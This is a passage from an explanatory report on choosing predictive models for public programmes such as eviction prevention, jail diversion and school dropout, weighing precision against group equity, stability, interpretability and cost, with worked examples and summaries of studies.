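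*Signed Exposure* (2026) contains a general proof that the slope of this trade-off depends on the difference between the two groups' chances at their own cut-offs. That difference is small when the groups' scores overlap heavily. In the paper's data, selecting the same share of each group reduced the total benefit by between 0.2 and 2.3 per cent.

### Equal recall, or more for the group with more need

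The Los Angeles researchers offered the City Attorney's Office two possible targets. The first was equal recall, meaning that the list reaches the same share of the people in each group who return. The second was recall in proportion to need, which gives higher recall to groups whose members return more often. The office could also choose whether to keep the list at 150 places or add places for the under-served groups without removing anyone.

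| Target | Precision with 150 places | List length if nobody loses a place |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.7% | 150 |
| Equal recall | 70.7% | 218 |
| Recall in proportion to need | 70.7% | 228 |

With 150 places, the two-point drop in precision amounts to three people, since 106 of those listed came back instead of 109. Adding places would have meant preparing about 50% more plans.

Equal recall keeps a programme from widening an existing gap, while proportional recall narrows the gap. In the eviction programme, about 8.6 per cent of northern tenants in arrears will lose their homes, against 13.3 per cent of southern ones, so the southern rate is 1.56 times as high. Suppose that every visit prevents an eviction. Equal recall of 11 per cent would cut both rates by 11 per cent, leaving the ratio at 1.56. Proportional recall, at 9 per cent in the north and 14 per cent in the south, would also reach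 110 tenants in need, but it would cut the ratio to about 1.47. Both results assume that the help works equally well for everyone, which Rodolfa and colleagues say a programme needs to test.

The targets in Los Angeles were 0.66 per cent for white people, 0.80 per cent for Hispanic people and 1.04 per cent for Black people, which implies that Black people in the data returned about 1.6 times as often as white people. Equal recall and proportional recall had the same precision, but with the list kept at 150 places, equal recall would have put fewer Black people on it than the unadjusted model did, while proportional recall would have left their number about the same.

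Return rates also depend on where the police make arrests. That matters less here than usual, because the unit wants to help people who face a new case, whatever led to it. In a punitive programme, the same rule would direct more punishment at the groups the police already watch most closely.

The figure of 70.7 per cent needs some caution because it seems to come from the same six months whose outcomes the researchers used to set the cut-offs. A stricter test would set the cut-offs on one period and apply them to the next.

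### Four more programmes

Rodolfa and colleagues did this repeatedly in their four-setting study. Three of the settings appeared earlier: mental-health outreach in Johnson County, housing inspections in San José and school dropout in El Salvador. For the fourth, they used public data from DonorsChoose, a website where teachers ask for donations towards classroom supplies.

| Programme | Outcome predicted | Base rate | k | Groups compared | Test periods | p-value for change in precision |
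|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson County | Jail booking within a year | 12% | 500 | Race and ethnicity | 10 | 0.84 |
| San José | Serious housing violation | 43% | 500 | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods | 9 | 0.47 |
| El Salvador | Not returning to school | 25% | 10,000 | Over-age students and others | 5 | 0.71 |
| DonorsChoose | Appeal not fully funded | 24% | 1,000 | Poorer and other schools | 10 | 0.83 |

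Without adjustment, recall in Johnson County was about 50 per cent higher for white people than for others, and in El Salvador the disparity reached 250 per cent. Group-specific thresholds reduced the disparities substantially in all four programmes and never changed precision by more than one percentage point. These changes in precision were much smaller than the models' gains over simpler methods. The Johnson County model was a 12 per cent improvement on ranking people by their bookings in the previous year, and the San José model was 30 per cent more precise than the city's existing system of risk tiers.

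In a separate experiment on one Johnson County test period, the researchers adjusted every model in their grid. Precision fell by an average of 0.06 percentage points. The standard deviation was 0.87 percentage points, or about four people on a list of 500, so the adjustment slightly raised precision for some models and slightly lowered it for others.

Each programme's main comparison involved only one characteristic. Equal recall for richer and poorer neighbourhoods doesn't guarantee equal recall for men and women, and the researchers note that improving one might worsen the other.

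### What a non-significant difference can show

None of the four changes in precision was statistically significant. A p-value of 0.84 means that if the thresholds had no effect on precision, chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one 84 per cent of the time. It does not mean that the probability of no effect is 84 per cent. A test with few periods can also easily miss a real loss of precision.

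If the difference in precision varies from one period to the next with a standard deviation of three percentage points, a 95 per cent interval around the average of ten periods would extend about 2.1 points either way. With five periods, as in El Salvador, it would extend about 3.7 points, which is 370 students at risk of dropping out on a list of 10,000. A loss of that size could fail to reach statistical significance, though the ministry would surely want to know about it. Successive periods also include many of the same people, so ten of them provide less information than ten independent trials.

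The sizes of the observed differences are better evidence than the p-values. All four differences were below one point, in programmes with different outcomes, groups and list lengths. Whether one point is negligible depends on the programme, since one point is five people in Johnson County and 100 students in El Salvador. An institution that wants to show that equity barely reduces precision should first state the largest loss it would accept, then check that the whole confidence interval for the loss falls within that limit.

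### Does a wider search remove the trade-off?

De Unánue and Sobrino cite both studies and say that trade-offs look inevitable only because people evaluate single algorithms. They say the Pareto front is much richer when an institution explores every way of building the data product.

The Johnson County experiment is poor support for this. Searching a large grid of trained models gave the researchers precision, but every unadjusted model had a significant disparity in recall, so no selection rule could have found an equitable one. Adjusting the thresholds removed the disparity equally well whether the researchers adjusted all the models before choosing one or chose the most precise model and adjusted only that.

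Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, compared a wider set of remedies on four policy problems. They tried deleting the sensitive characteristic from the data, resampling the training cases, adding a fairness constraint to training, choosing among finished models, and setting a separate threshold for each group. Separate thresholds consistently removed disparities, but most of the other methods worked inconsistently, and choosing among models generally lowered precision considerably.

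Constrained training can fail to make selection more equitable when places are limited. The algorithm equalises error rates at its own cutoff between yes and no, but the institution selects the top k, where the rates may be far apart. On the Johnson County data, the top 500 from a constrained model were no more equitable than the top 500 from an ordinary one.

More searching can make equity worse. The four-setting study also tested composite models, which use the best model for each group and then combine the lists. In Johnson County, these did less well than a single adjusted model at equalising recall for Hispanic people, who made up about 11 per cent of each cohort, especially when the list was short. Rodolfa and colleagues suspect that the chosen model's precision is overstated for such a small group, so the procedure reserves too few places for its members. When they resampled the data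 to raise the Hispanic share above 20 per cent, the composites did about as well as the single model.

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, had reached a similar conclusion about thresholds on a much larger scale. They trained 11,000 models, mostly on American census survey data, using 20 combinations of learning algorithm and fairness method. For each task, they took the most accurate model and varied its group-specific thresholds to trade accuracy against differences in error rates. At any given difference in error rates, the adjusted model was at least as accurate as every other model they had trained. Reducing the differences between groups still lowered accuracy somewhat.

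To make the comparison fair, Cruz and Hardt also reset each fairness-trained model's thresholds to maximise its accuracy, which showed how good its underlying scores were. Some methods that had seemed to handle fairness better simply had better scores. The study measured accuracy over everybody, so it doesn't directly show how much precision an institution that acts on a short list would lose. But one model with adjustable thresholds covered the whole Pareto front, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the trade-off comes from looking at one algorithm at a time.

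De Unánue and Sobrino could reply that thresholds are part of the data product too. Their explanation would then be true, but only because the search includes one particular remedy. A larger set of candidates also doesn't have to reduce the precision lost to equity. That loss is the gap between the most precise model and the most precise equitable one, and a wider search can raise the precision of both. Suppose it raises the first from 70 to 74 per cent and the second from 69 to 71. The city is better off whichever model it chooses, but the loss has grown from one point to three.

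The evidence for searching over data sources is better. Smith, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent*, studied property tax assessments using 26 million American home sales. Assessors who know little about individual homes tend to value them too close to the local average, which overtaxes the owners of cheap homes. In simulations, adding property features made assessments more accurate in most cases, and gains in accuracy and fairness coincided more than 99 per cent of the time.

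Smith and colleagues also derive the relationship between accuracy and fairness for one pair of measures. If the average error stays the same, the gain in fairness is half the sum of the rise in the variance of the predictions and the fall in the mean squared error. Better data tend to increase both terms, because the predictions stop bunching around the average and get closer to the true prices. These results show that present assessments are far enough from the Pareto front to improve on both objectives at once. Smith and colleagues leave open whether the trade-off disappears at the front.

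### When the cost should rise

Rodolfa and colleagues suggest two conditions under which using thresholds to even out recall would lower precision more. The first is a longer list. When places are scarce, the cut-off is high and many people just above and below it are in need, so moving a few places evens out recall. Further down the ranking, each extra place adds less recall, so the institution has to move more of them. This effect did not appear across the range of list lengths the researchers tested in Johnson County, where they found almost no difference in precision at any length.

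The second condition in *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* is a model that predicts much better for one group than for another. Bachmat and Livni Navon (2026) prove that the precision cost of equal recall then has no upper limit. Scarce resources don't prevent this and can make it worse.

Suppose two districts each have 5,000 tenants, 500 of them in need, and the city has 100 places. Good records in the first district let the model identify 100 tenants with a 90 per cent chance of being in need. Records in the second are so poor that the model gives every tenant there a 10 per cent chance.

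| Rule | Places, first district | Places, second district | Tenants in need reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 100 | 0 | 90 |
| Equal recall | 10 | 90 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Equal recall cuts precision from 90 to 18 per cent, and it gives most of the places to the district where the model is no better than a random draw. If each district had 50,000 tenants and still only 500 in need, a tenant drawn at random in that district would have a 1 per cent chance of being in need. Equal recall would then reach about two people in need in total.

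The last row uses a rule that Bachmat and Livni Navon adapt from research on dividing resources, which maximises the product of the groups' benefits. Here the benefits are 0.9 times the number of places in the first district and 0.1 times the number in the second, so the product is largest when each district gets 50 places. They prove that the loss of precision under this rule does have a limit. They also propose a version of equal recall that measures each group's recall against the number of people the programme could have reached by giving that group every place. That number is 90 tenants in the first district and 10 in the second, so giving each district 50 places would reach half of each.

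This extreme gap is hypothetical, and nothing like it seems to have occurred in the four programmes. A city that found one would probably do better to improve its records in the second district than to send caseworkers there almost at random.

### Larger costs in recent studies

Other recent studies report much larger losses, but they measure something different. In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, Narla (2026) applied group-specific thresholds in eight evaluations, covering fields such as lending, health care and education. Accuracy fell by between about zero and 16 percentage points. Part of this loss may be unrelated to fairness, because the software chose thresholds to maximise balanced accuracy, while the reported loss is in ordinary accuracy. Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to people with and without the outcome.

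Narla also found that thresholds can fail to reduce disparities. When two groups' selection rates differed by more than 20 percentage points, thresholds narrowed the gap in 9 of 14 cases. When the rates differed by less than 5 points, thresholds widened the gap in 3 of 4. Each of the five failures in the first set disappeared when Narla either required a minimum group size or set the thresholds on data that the model had not trained on. An institution whose list is already nearly equal may therefore do best to leave it unchanged, and one that adjusts its thresholds should set them on data not used for training.

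The largest figures come from the COMPAS data. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, required a model to label equal shares of Black people and others as high-risk. Measured accuracy fell by 30.93 per cent for Black people and 4.51 per cent for everyone else. They argue that these losses are overstated, because the model learns from outcomes shaped by biased arrests, and a fairer model looks inaccurate when it departs from them. This is a good reason to distrust the measured losses, but it doesn't establish that the true loss is zero, since, as they acknowledge, there is no reliable data on who commits crimes. Equal shares are also a more demanding target than equal recall when the groups' recorded rates differ.

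Meeting several fairness targets at once reduces accuracy further. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) reports an experiment that limited each of four disparity measures to 0.05, and even an idealised benchmark method lost accuracy. This is unsurprising given the impossibility results. None of these studies measures how much precision is lost by equalising recall on a list of fixed length, so they don't contradict the findings from Los Angeles or the four programmes. They do show that little can be inferred from those findings about an institution that measures equity differently or has no fixed number of places.

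### Similar people, different treatment

Critics object that group-specific thresholds treat similar people differently. In the eviction programme, a northern tenant with a 50 per cent chance of being in need would not get a visit, while a southern tenant with a 25 per cent chance would.

Rodolfa and colleagues reply that any method of trading precision for equity does this, though some methods hide it. If the city adopts Model 2 for equity, some northerner whom Model 1 would have listed loses a place. The city had information showing that this person was at high risk and chose not to use it. They add that ignoring group membership has proved a poor way to achieve fairness.

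The reply works against anyone who would accept Model 2 but reject thresholds because somebody loses a place, but the two still differ. With Model 2, the city considers the districts once, when it chooses the model, and could then apply one cut-off to everybody. With thresholds, it uses each tenant's district in each decision, and an official may have to tell a northerner that a southerner with the same score got help. Adding places, as the Los Angeles office could have done, reduces this problem because nobody on the original list is worse off, but people just below the northern cut-off could still complain.

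The difference may also matter in law, especially when the groups are racial. Some American legal scholars think that the Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano*, an employment case, might prohibit adjusting a model's results by race after the fact. Others answer that the harm there came from withdrawing a benefit already awarded, so the decision would not prevent an agency from changing how it makes future selections. An institution that cannot use group membership in individual decisions has to rely on other remedies, such as choosing among models, which would not have been enough in Johnson County.

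## How do stability, interpretability and cost enter the choice?

Precision and recall are both calculated from counts of people, so a city can describe a trade-off between precision and equity in terms of tenants reached and missed. Stability, interpretability and cost are harder to compare with these measures. "Stability" covers two properties, and a model can have one without the other. Interpretability has no agreed unit. Cost is measured in money, but it matters mainly because of what else the money could buy.

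### Steady results and steady decisions

A model's performance is stable if its precision stays about the same from one period to the next, which managers need when they plan staff time. Its decisions are stable if the same person gets the same answer after analysts retrain it. A tenant has reason to complain if retraining drops them from the list when nothing in their life has changed.

The standard deviation of precision across test periods measures steady performance. If pₜ is precision in period t, p̄ is the average and T is the number of periods, then

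standard deviation = √(Σ(pₜ − p̄)² ÷ T).

For decisions, *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) uses churn, the share of people whose prediction differs between two successive versions of a model. Churn can look reassuringly small when an institution acts on a short list. If retraining replaces 80 of the city's 200 names, only 160 of 10,000 predictions change, so churn is 1.6 per cent, although two-fifths of the list is new. A better measure for a list of fixed length is

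turnover = 1 − (names on both lists ÷ k).

Both versions have to score the same people on the same date, or the measure will also pick up real changes in their circumstances.

Suppose the city has two more candidates, with the same average precision.

| | Precision over four years | Mean | Standard deviation | Names kept after retraining | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 6 | 61, 60, 60, 59% | 60% | 0.7 points | 120 of 200 | 40% |
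| Model 7 | 66, 62, 58, 54% | 60% | 4.5 points | 180 of 200 | 10% |

Model 6's performance is steadier than Model 7's, although its decisions change more. Model 6 can replace 80 names without losing precision if the tenants it drops and those it adds are equally likely to be in need, which is common near the cut-off. Model 7 keeps picking the same kind of tenant, and over the years fewer of those tenants turn out to be in need.

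The standard deviation ignores order, so Model 7 would get the same 4.5 points if its precision had risen from 54 to 66 per cent. It also includes variation due to chance. With k = 200 and a true precision of 60 per cent, chance alone typically moves each year's result by about 3.5 points. Model 6 has varied less than that, so its steadiness is partly luck. Model 7's decline could be luck too, though chance would put four different results in falling order only one time in 24. With so few years of evidence, the city shouldn't give up much precision for a lower standard deviation.

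*Data quality dimensions for fair AI* (2023) instead counts a classifier as reliable over a period if its performance falls by less than a chosen amount. With a limit of ten points, Model 7 would not count as reliable, because it has lost 12.

### What retraining changes

Better accuracy doesn't guarantee stable decisions. *Predictive Churn* gives the example of replacing a model that is 90 per cent accurate with one that is 91 per cent accurate. If the new model only corrects old mistakes, churn (the share of people whose prediction changes) is 1 per cent. If it corrects all the old mistakes but makes new ones for a different 9 per cent of people, churn is 19 per cent. Adam (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, argues that new mistakes on cases the old model got right erode users' trust, and proposes combining the new model's predictions with those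 of the previous version.

Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measure how often retraining changes the decision about one person. They train a model B times and take the share of pairs of versions that disagree about that person. If m versions put a tenant on the list, the share is

flip rate = 2m(B − m) ÷ [B(B − 1)].

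A tenant listed by seven versions out of ten has a flip rate of 42/90, or 47 per cent, while one listed by nine has a flip rate of 20 per cent.

Miller and Blume trained logistic regressions and neural networks 100 times each on simulated data. With 500 training cases, all of them were 72 to 74 per cent accurate. But for people whose true risk was between 40 and 50 per cent, the middle 95 per cent of predicted risks covered 26 percentage points under standard logistic regression and 49 points under the larger network. With 5,000 cases, the ranges shrank to 8 and 15 points. When the same 500 cases were used every time, the network's predictions still covered 14 points because of the random numbers used in training, while the logistic regression always gave the same answer.

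They then predicted deaths within 30 days of a heart attack, using data from a clinical trial in which 7 per cent of patients died. The networks' predictions again varied more, but mostly for patients far above the 7 per cent threshold for action, and therefore much of this variation did not affect decisions. This is less reassuring for an institution that works from a short list, because its cut-off lies among the highest scores, where the networks varied most.

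Some of this variation comes from the data, and no choice of algorithm can remove it entirely. George, Needell and Ustun (2025), in *Observational Multiplicity*, point out that training data record whether each person had the outcome, not how likely it was. By chance, the same people could have had different outcomes, which would have produced different labels and a different model. To estimate how far each person's score would move, George and colleagues use a fitted model's probabilities to redraw the labels, retrain the model and repeat the process. Scores tend to be less stable for people with unusual circumstances, because the data include fewer people like them. If 400 tenants in the data resemble someone with a 40 per cent chance of eviction, the share of them evicted will typically be within about 2.4 points of 40 per cent. If only 25 do, the typical error is nearly ten points.

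An institution can find many of the unstable cases cheaply by training one extra model on a resampled version of the data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) used such a model to rank predictions by their risk of flipping. This worked better than the original model's own uncertainty on all eight chemistry datasets tested. The city could do the same and ask caseworkers to look first at tenants on whom the two models disagree.

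How much an institution should value steady decisions in themselves is disputable. A model that is never retrained has no churn, but the purpose of retraining is to change some decisions. Sometimes leaving a model alone does little harm. *Tree Boosting Methods for Balanced and Imbalanced Classification* (2025) tested a risk model on five successive batches of later cases. The model's average F1 score was 0.87 whether it was retrained before each batch or trained only once, although the model trained once did slightly worse on the last two batches. An agency in that position could retrain less often and have steadier decisions at lower cost, but a city where rents are rising quickly probably could not.

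### Is a fair model still fair after retraining?

Experiments that measure stability together with accuracy and fairness give mixed results. *Through the Data Management Lens* (2021) ran a range of fair classification methods ten times each on random splits of a public income dataset and found that accuracy and fairness both varied little. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (2024) instead prepared bank marketing data in different ways. Models that were more accurate than others under one preparation were usually more accurate under the rest. But when the models were ranked by how equal their error rates were, the average correlation between rankings was 0.04, which is almost no relationship. In these rankings, the second-best model under one preparation was the second-worst under another.

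These results are compatible, because drawing a different random sample is a smaller change than redefining the data. But resampling can still change the results a lot when outcomes are hard to predict. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) retrained models many times on the COMPAS data. In one run, the false positive rate was 20.1 per cent for non-white defendants and 10.1 per cent for white ones. In another, the rates were 17.4 and 21.2 per cent, so the disparity reversed. Averaged over many models, the results were close to fair. A city that chooses a model for its recall ratio should therefore test that ratio over several retrainings before relying on it.

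How an agency retrains its models also matters. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) cites work by Bilionis and colleagues in which fairness and stability developed differently depending on whether models learned from all the data so far or only from the latest batch. In *Towards Stable Machine Learning Model Retraining* (2024), Bertsimas, Digalakis and colleagues treat the update as a choice among undominated options. They look for a sequence of models, one for each new batch of data, that gives the best available trade-offs between predictive power and a consistent model structure.

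*Detecting trade-offs between fairness, stability, and accuracy* (2025) concludes from its experiments that many models have comparable accuracy, but only one or a few are "best" when they must also be fair and stable. This can be true if the institution sets minimum standards that few models meet. Without such standards, adding an objective usually leaves more undominated models to choose from.

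### Models people can read

An institution can make its decisions understandable by using a model that people can read directly, such as a checklist, a short points system or a small decision tree. Alternatively, it can keep a complicated model and add an explanation of each score, usually a list of the features that raised or lowered it most. A caseworker can work out a readable model's score by hand, whereas an added explanation summarises a calculation that nobody can follow in full.

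Many analysts assume that a readable model must be less accurate. The statistician Leo Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict. He also named the "Rashomon effect", in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model whose average loss is within a stated tolerance of the lowest.

In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) use Breiman's second idea to argue against his first in four steps.

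1. The Rashomon set of a complicated class of models, such as deep decision trees, is large enough to contain several separate neighbourhoods of similar models.
2. Every good complicated model has a simple model close to it, with predictions that differ by no more than a small amount.
3. Small changes in predictions cause only small changes in loss.
4. Each neighbourhood therefore contains a simple model that is about as good as the complicated ones around it.

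A simplified calculation shows why the size of the set of good models matters. Suppose 500 simple models are scattered at random among the complicated ones. If 1 per cent of the complicated models are good, the chance that at least one simple model is good is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If only 0.01 per cent are good, the chance is about 5 per cent. Semenova and colleagues use a random sample like this as an illustration and say that real simple models are not chosen that way.

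Step 2 is the most doubtful. If eviction depends on a combination of circumstances that no short checklist can express, the simple models may all be far from the good ones. Semenova and colleagues accept that most of the conditions are hard to check in practice, but they note that when several very different algorithms perform about equally well on the same data, the Rashomon set is probably large and searching for a simple model is worthwhile.

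By that test, the Zacatecas prosecutors had little reason to expect a good simple model, because their random forest was far more precise than logistic regression or a single decision tree. Rudin (2025) offers a possible reply in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, that analysts often judge simple models by poor examples. Breiman's tree-growing algorithm chose one split at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree. Modern software can find accurate small trees in seconds or minutes. Nobody seems to have tried this on the Zacatecas files, so a good simple model may still exist.

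Rudin limits the claim to problems with noisy outcomes, where two people with identical records can have different results. On these problems, complicated models tend to fit chance patterns in the training data, so analysts do better with simpler classes. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found on 19 datasets that these simpler classes also contain a larger share of good models. Recognising objects in photographs is not noisy in this way, because a picture of a chair always contains a chair, and complex neural networks do much better there. Eviction, school dropout and reoffending are all noisy, so the argument applies well to public programmes.

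Readability can also improve accuracy indirectly. Rudin's team predicted fires and explosions in New York's manholes and found that more complicated methods did no better than logistic regression. Power engineers could read the logistic regression, and their comments helped the team correct the data and redefine the problem.

The theorem still guarantees less than an institution needs. In the proof, a "simple" model is one from a smaller class, and a caseworker may not understand it. A "good" model is one with low average loss, and it may still have low precision among the top k. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues came closer to the practical question when they used their German jobseeker data to compare a complex model with a decision tree only four levels deep, which fits on a sheet of paper. The tree explained about 5 per cent less of the variation in how long people stayed unemployed, and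 its recall was between 1 and 8 per cent lower, depending on how many people the office could screen. But a four-level tree sorts everybody into at most 16 groups, so many jobseekers have the same score. The study broke ties at random, but an employment office would need a rule it could defend.

### Do added explanations improve decisions?

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three professional fraud analysts reviewing real transactions from an online retailer. The retailer's model automatically approves low-risk purchases and blocks high-risk ones. The analysts reviewed the rest, and could approve a purchase, decline it or pass it to a senior colleague.

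The researchers randomly divided transactions among seven conditions, with 500 in each. Analysts saw only the transaction data in one condition, the data and the model's score in another, and the data, the score and an explanation in the other five. Three of those five used popular explanation methods (TreeSHAP, TreeInterpreter and LIME), each of which listed the six most influential features. The other two used sham explanations, one with features picked at random and one with plainly irrelevant features, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

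The main outcome was the revenue lost through wrong decisions, as a percentage of what perfect decisions would have earned. Approving a fraudulent $100 purchase counted as a $300 loss, to allow for penalties and further fraud. Blocking a legitimate $100 purchase counted as an $80 loss, because some customers would pay another way.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Accuracy |
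|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79 seconds | 76.6% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 seconds | 82.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67 seconds | 81.9% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 seconds | 80.9% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 seconds | 83.2% |
| With random features | 9.0% | 56 seconds | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 seconds | 81.2% |

The score made the analysts faster, mainly because they passed fewer cases upwards, and each such case counted as ten extra minutes. None of the explanations significantly changed the revenue lost, and taken together they slowed the analysts down. Sham explanations led to about the same results as real ones. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations, and were sure of their decision in 27 to 36 per cent of cases, compared with 24 per cent with the score alone. An agency that judged the explanations by whether its staff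 liked them would have wrongly concluded that they helped.

An earlier experiment in the same setting, *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), was more favourable to explanations. According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, it found that scores made analysts faster but less accurate, and that explanations restored much of the lost accuracy. But half of its transactions were fraudulent, compared with 15 per cent in reality, and it treated all mistakes as equally costly. Amarasinghe and colleagues also criticise a study in which five anaesthetists predicted dangerously low oxygen levels better with a model and explanations than with neither. The study had no condition with the model alone, so it cannot show whether the explanations helped.

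De Unánue and Sobrino cite this work to argue that explanations should be judged by their effects, and it supports that claim. It is weaker evidence that explanations are useless, because only three analysts took part, they saw the conditions in sequence, and they had plenty of experience to rely on when they had no explanations. The experiment also measured only the speed and quality of staff decisions. A tenant who wants to contest a low score needs to know what produced it, even if that information doesn't make the caseworker faster.

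### What a better model has to be worth

The cost of a model includes collecting data, computing, retraining and the staff time needed to use it. Staff time is easy to overlook. In the fraud experiment, TreeSHAP added 16 seconds to the average decision, which would come to about 440 hours for an agency that reviews 100,000 cases a year. Measuring stability adds to the computing cost. Miller and Blume trained every model 100 times, which they warn may be demanding with large models.

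An institution can compare these costs with gains in precision by converting them into places. Suppose a more complicated model would cost the first city an extra £20,000 a year. At the earlier figures of £2,000 a place and a 40 per cent chance of need just below the cut-off, that money would pay for ten more places and reach four more tenants in need. To match this, the 200 tenants selected by the complicated model would have to include at least four more in need, a rise in precision of two percentage points.

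Juan Carlos Perdomo generalised this comparison in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023), which introduced the prediction-access ratio described earlier. By the paper's definition, a model is good enough once money would do more good expanding the programme than improving the model.

In the German data, about 15 per cent of new jobseekers stay unemployed for more than a year. Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues found that screening the 10 per cent with the highest predicted risk reached 28 per cent of this group, and that screening 25 per cent reached 56 per cent. In an office with 10,000 jobseekers, 1,500 of them at risk, screening 1,000 people would therefore reach 420 of those at risk, and screening 2,500 would reach 840.

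| People screened | At-risk people reached | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 420 | 42% |
| 2,500 | 840 | 34% |

The extra 1,500 screenings reach 420 more people, or 28 for every 100 screenings. Suppose the office can screen 1,000 people and is considering the four-level tree, which would reach 5 per cent fewer of those at risk, or 399 instead of 420. It could make up the difference of 21 with at most about 75 more screenings (75 × 0.28 = 21), and probably fewer, because precision is higher near the top of the ranking. The complex model is therefore worth its extra cost only if that cost is below the price of about 75 screenings. This example covers only how many people are identified, not whether the support they then receive helps them find work.

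Fischer-Abaigar, Aiken and colleagues (2026), in *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems*, use actual prices and survey data on 4,694 households to simulate a cash transfer programme in Ethiopia. A short survey to estimate a household's poverty costs about $13, and each transfer is $100, both adjusted for local prices. The planner can survey more households, which improves the targeting, or pay more of them. The paper shows how much the best choice depends on the programme's values.

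If the aim is to reach as many households below the poverty line as possible, a small increase in the share of households paid reaches far more of them than an equal increase in the share surveyed, but it also costs about eight times as much. In a typical programme, which surveys 20 per cent of households and pays 5 per cent, the extra cost offsets the extra benefit, so the balance between surveying and paying is about right.

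The conclusion changes if money matters more to poorer households. The 2026 study then used a standard formula from development economics. For a household with yearly consumption w and a transfer b, the gain is

[1/w² − 1/(w + b)²] ÷ 2.

By this formula, $100 does seven times as much good for a household living on $500 as for one living on $1,000. This makes it valuable to tell the very poor from the fairly poor, so the planner should spend much of the early budget on surveys. The two aims lead to different programmes, even though both put poor households first.

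But more data isn't always worth collecting. When the same researchers studied German jobseekers again, most of the benefit of prediction came from records of people's past dealings with the employment agency. Information from other sources added little, so a simple rule based on the agency's records might be enough.

### Scales and minimum requirements

Cost should be treated as a quantity to trade off against other values, because the city can convert pounds into places and places into tenants reached, and then compare the result with a gain in precision. A fixed budget still limits what the city can spend.

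Steady performance can also be measured on a scale, but an agency mostly needs protection against a year in which the model does worse than its staff would have done. De Unánue and Sobrino's standard of beating present practice suggests a minimum requirement that the model do so in every test period, not only on average. For steady decisions, a maximum on turnover makes more sense than a score, because less turnover is not always better. The city might allow retraining to replace up to a fifth of the list and require an explanation for anything more.

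Interpretability is harder to measure on a scale than stability or cost. Analysts can count a model's inputs, but a model with 12 inputs isn't twice as easy to understand as one with 24. A practical test would be whether caseworkers can correctly explain, for a sample of real cases, why each person is or isn't on the list. If the institution owes people reasons, an extra half point of precision should not make up for failing this test.

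Minimum requirements can decide the choice, so officials need to set them as carefully as weights. Among the five candidates compared earlier, suppose the city requires precision of at least 0.62 in the worst year and no more than 60 inputs. Only C and D pass, and C dominates D, so the city chooses C. If the city lowers the precision requirement to 0.60, E also passes, and E has by far the best recall ratio. With 200 places, a two-point difference in a single year could easily be due to chance, so it is a weak reason to exclude the most equitable model.

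## What do many equally accurate models permit, and what do they oblige?

A difference of a point or two in precision on a short list may be due to chance, so an institution often ends up with several models that it cannot rank by accuracy. If one of them treats groups more equally or is easier to understand, the institution can choose it with little or no loss of accuracy. But having alternatives makes a choice harder to defend. A lender that keeps a model with a large racial disparity may have to explain why it didn't use a fairer one that was just as accurate. An applicant it refuses can object that an equally accurate model would have accepted them.

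### How much near-equal models disagree

The previous section defined the Rashomon set, the set of near-best models, by average loss. Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, define it by accuracy instead. If g₀ is the most accurate model in a class H and ε is the tolerance, then

R = {g in H : accuracy of g ≥ accuracy of g₀ − ε}.

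Model multiplicity means that equally accurate models differ in some other respect. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (Heilmann, Corbucci and Cerrato, 2026) defines it more generally. Two models show multiplicity if they perform within a tolerance of each other on every required measure, but differ by more than a specified amount on something else, such as their predictions for individuals, their fairness or the explanations they yield.

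The choice of measure matters a great deal when the list is short. In the eviction programme, Model 1 classifies 90.4 per cent of the 10,000 tenants correctly, and a random draw of 200 classifies 88.4 per cent correctly. The random draw would therefore be in the Rashomon set if the tolerance were two percentage points on accuracy. If the same tolerance applied to precision at 200, a list would need at least 116 tenants in need to qualify. An institution that acts on the top k should therefore define the set by precision at k.

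Suppose the city can help four of ten tenants, and only A, B, C and D are in need. Four models each list three tenants in need and one who is not, so each has 75 per cent precision and 80 per cent accuracy.

| Tenant | In need? | Model W | Model X | Model Y | Model Z | Conflict ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | listed | listed | listed | listed | 0 |
| B | yes | listed | listed | – | listed | 0.25 |
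| C | yes | listed | – | listed | – | 0.5 |
| D | yes | – | listed | listed | listed | 0.25 |
| E | no | listed | listed | – | – | 0.5 |
| F | no | – | – | listed | – | 0.25 |
| G | no | – | – | – | listed | 0.25 |
| H, I, J | no | – | – | – | – | 0 |

Suppose the city uses Model W. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different result from at least one other model in the set. Here it is 60 per cent (B to G). Discrepancy is the largest share of results that would change if the city switched to one other model. The switch to Model Y changes the most results, those of B, D, E and F, so discrepancy is 40 per cent.

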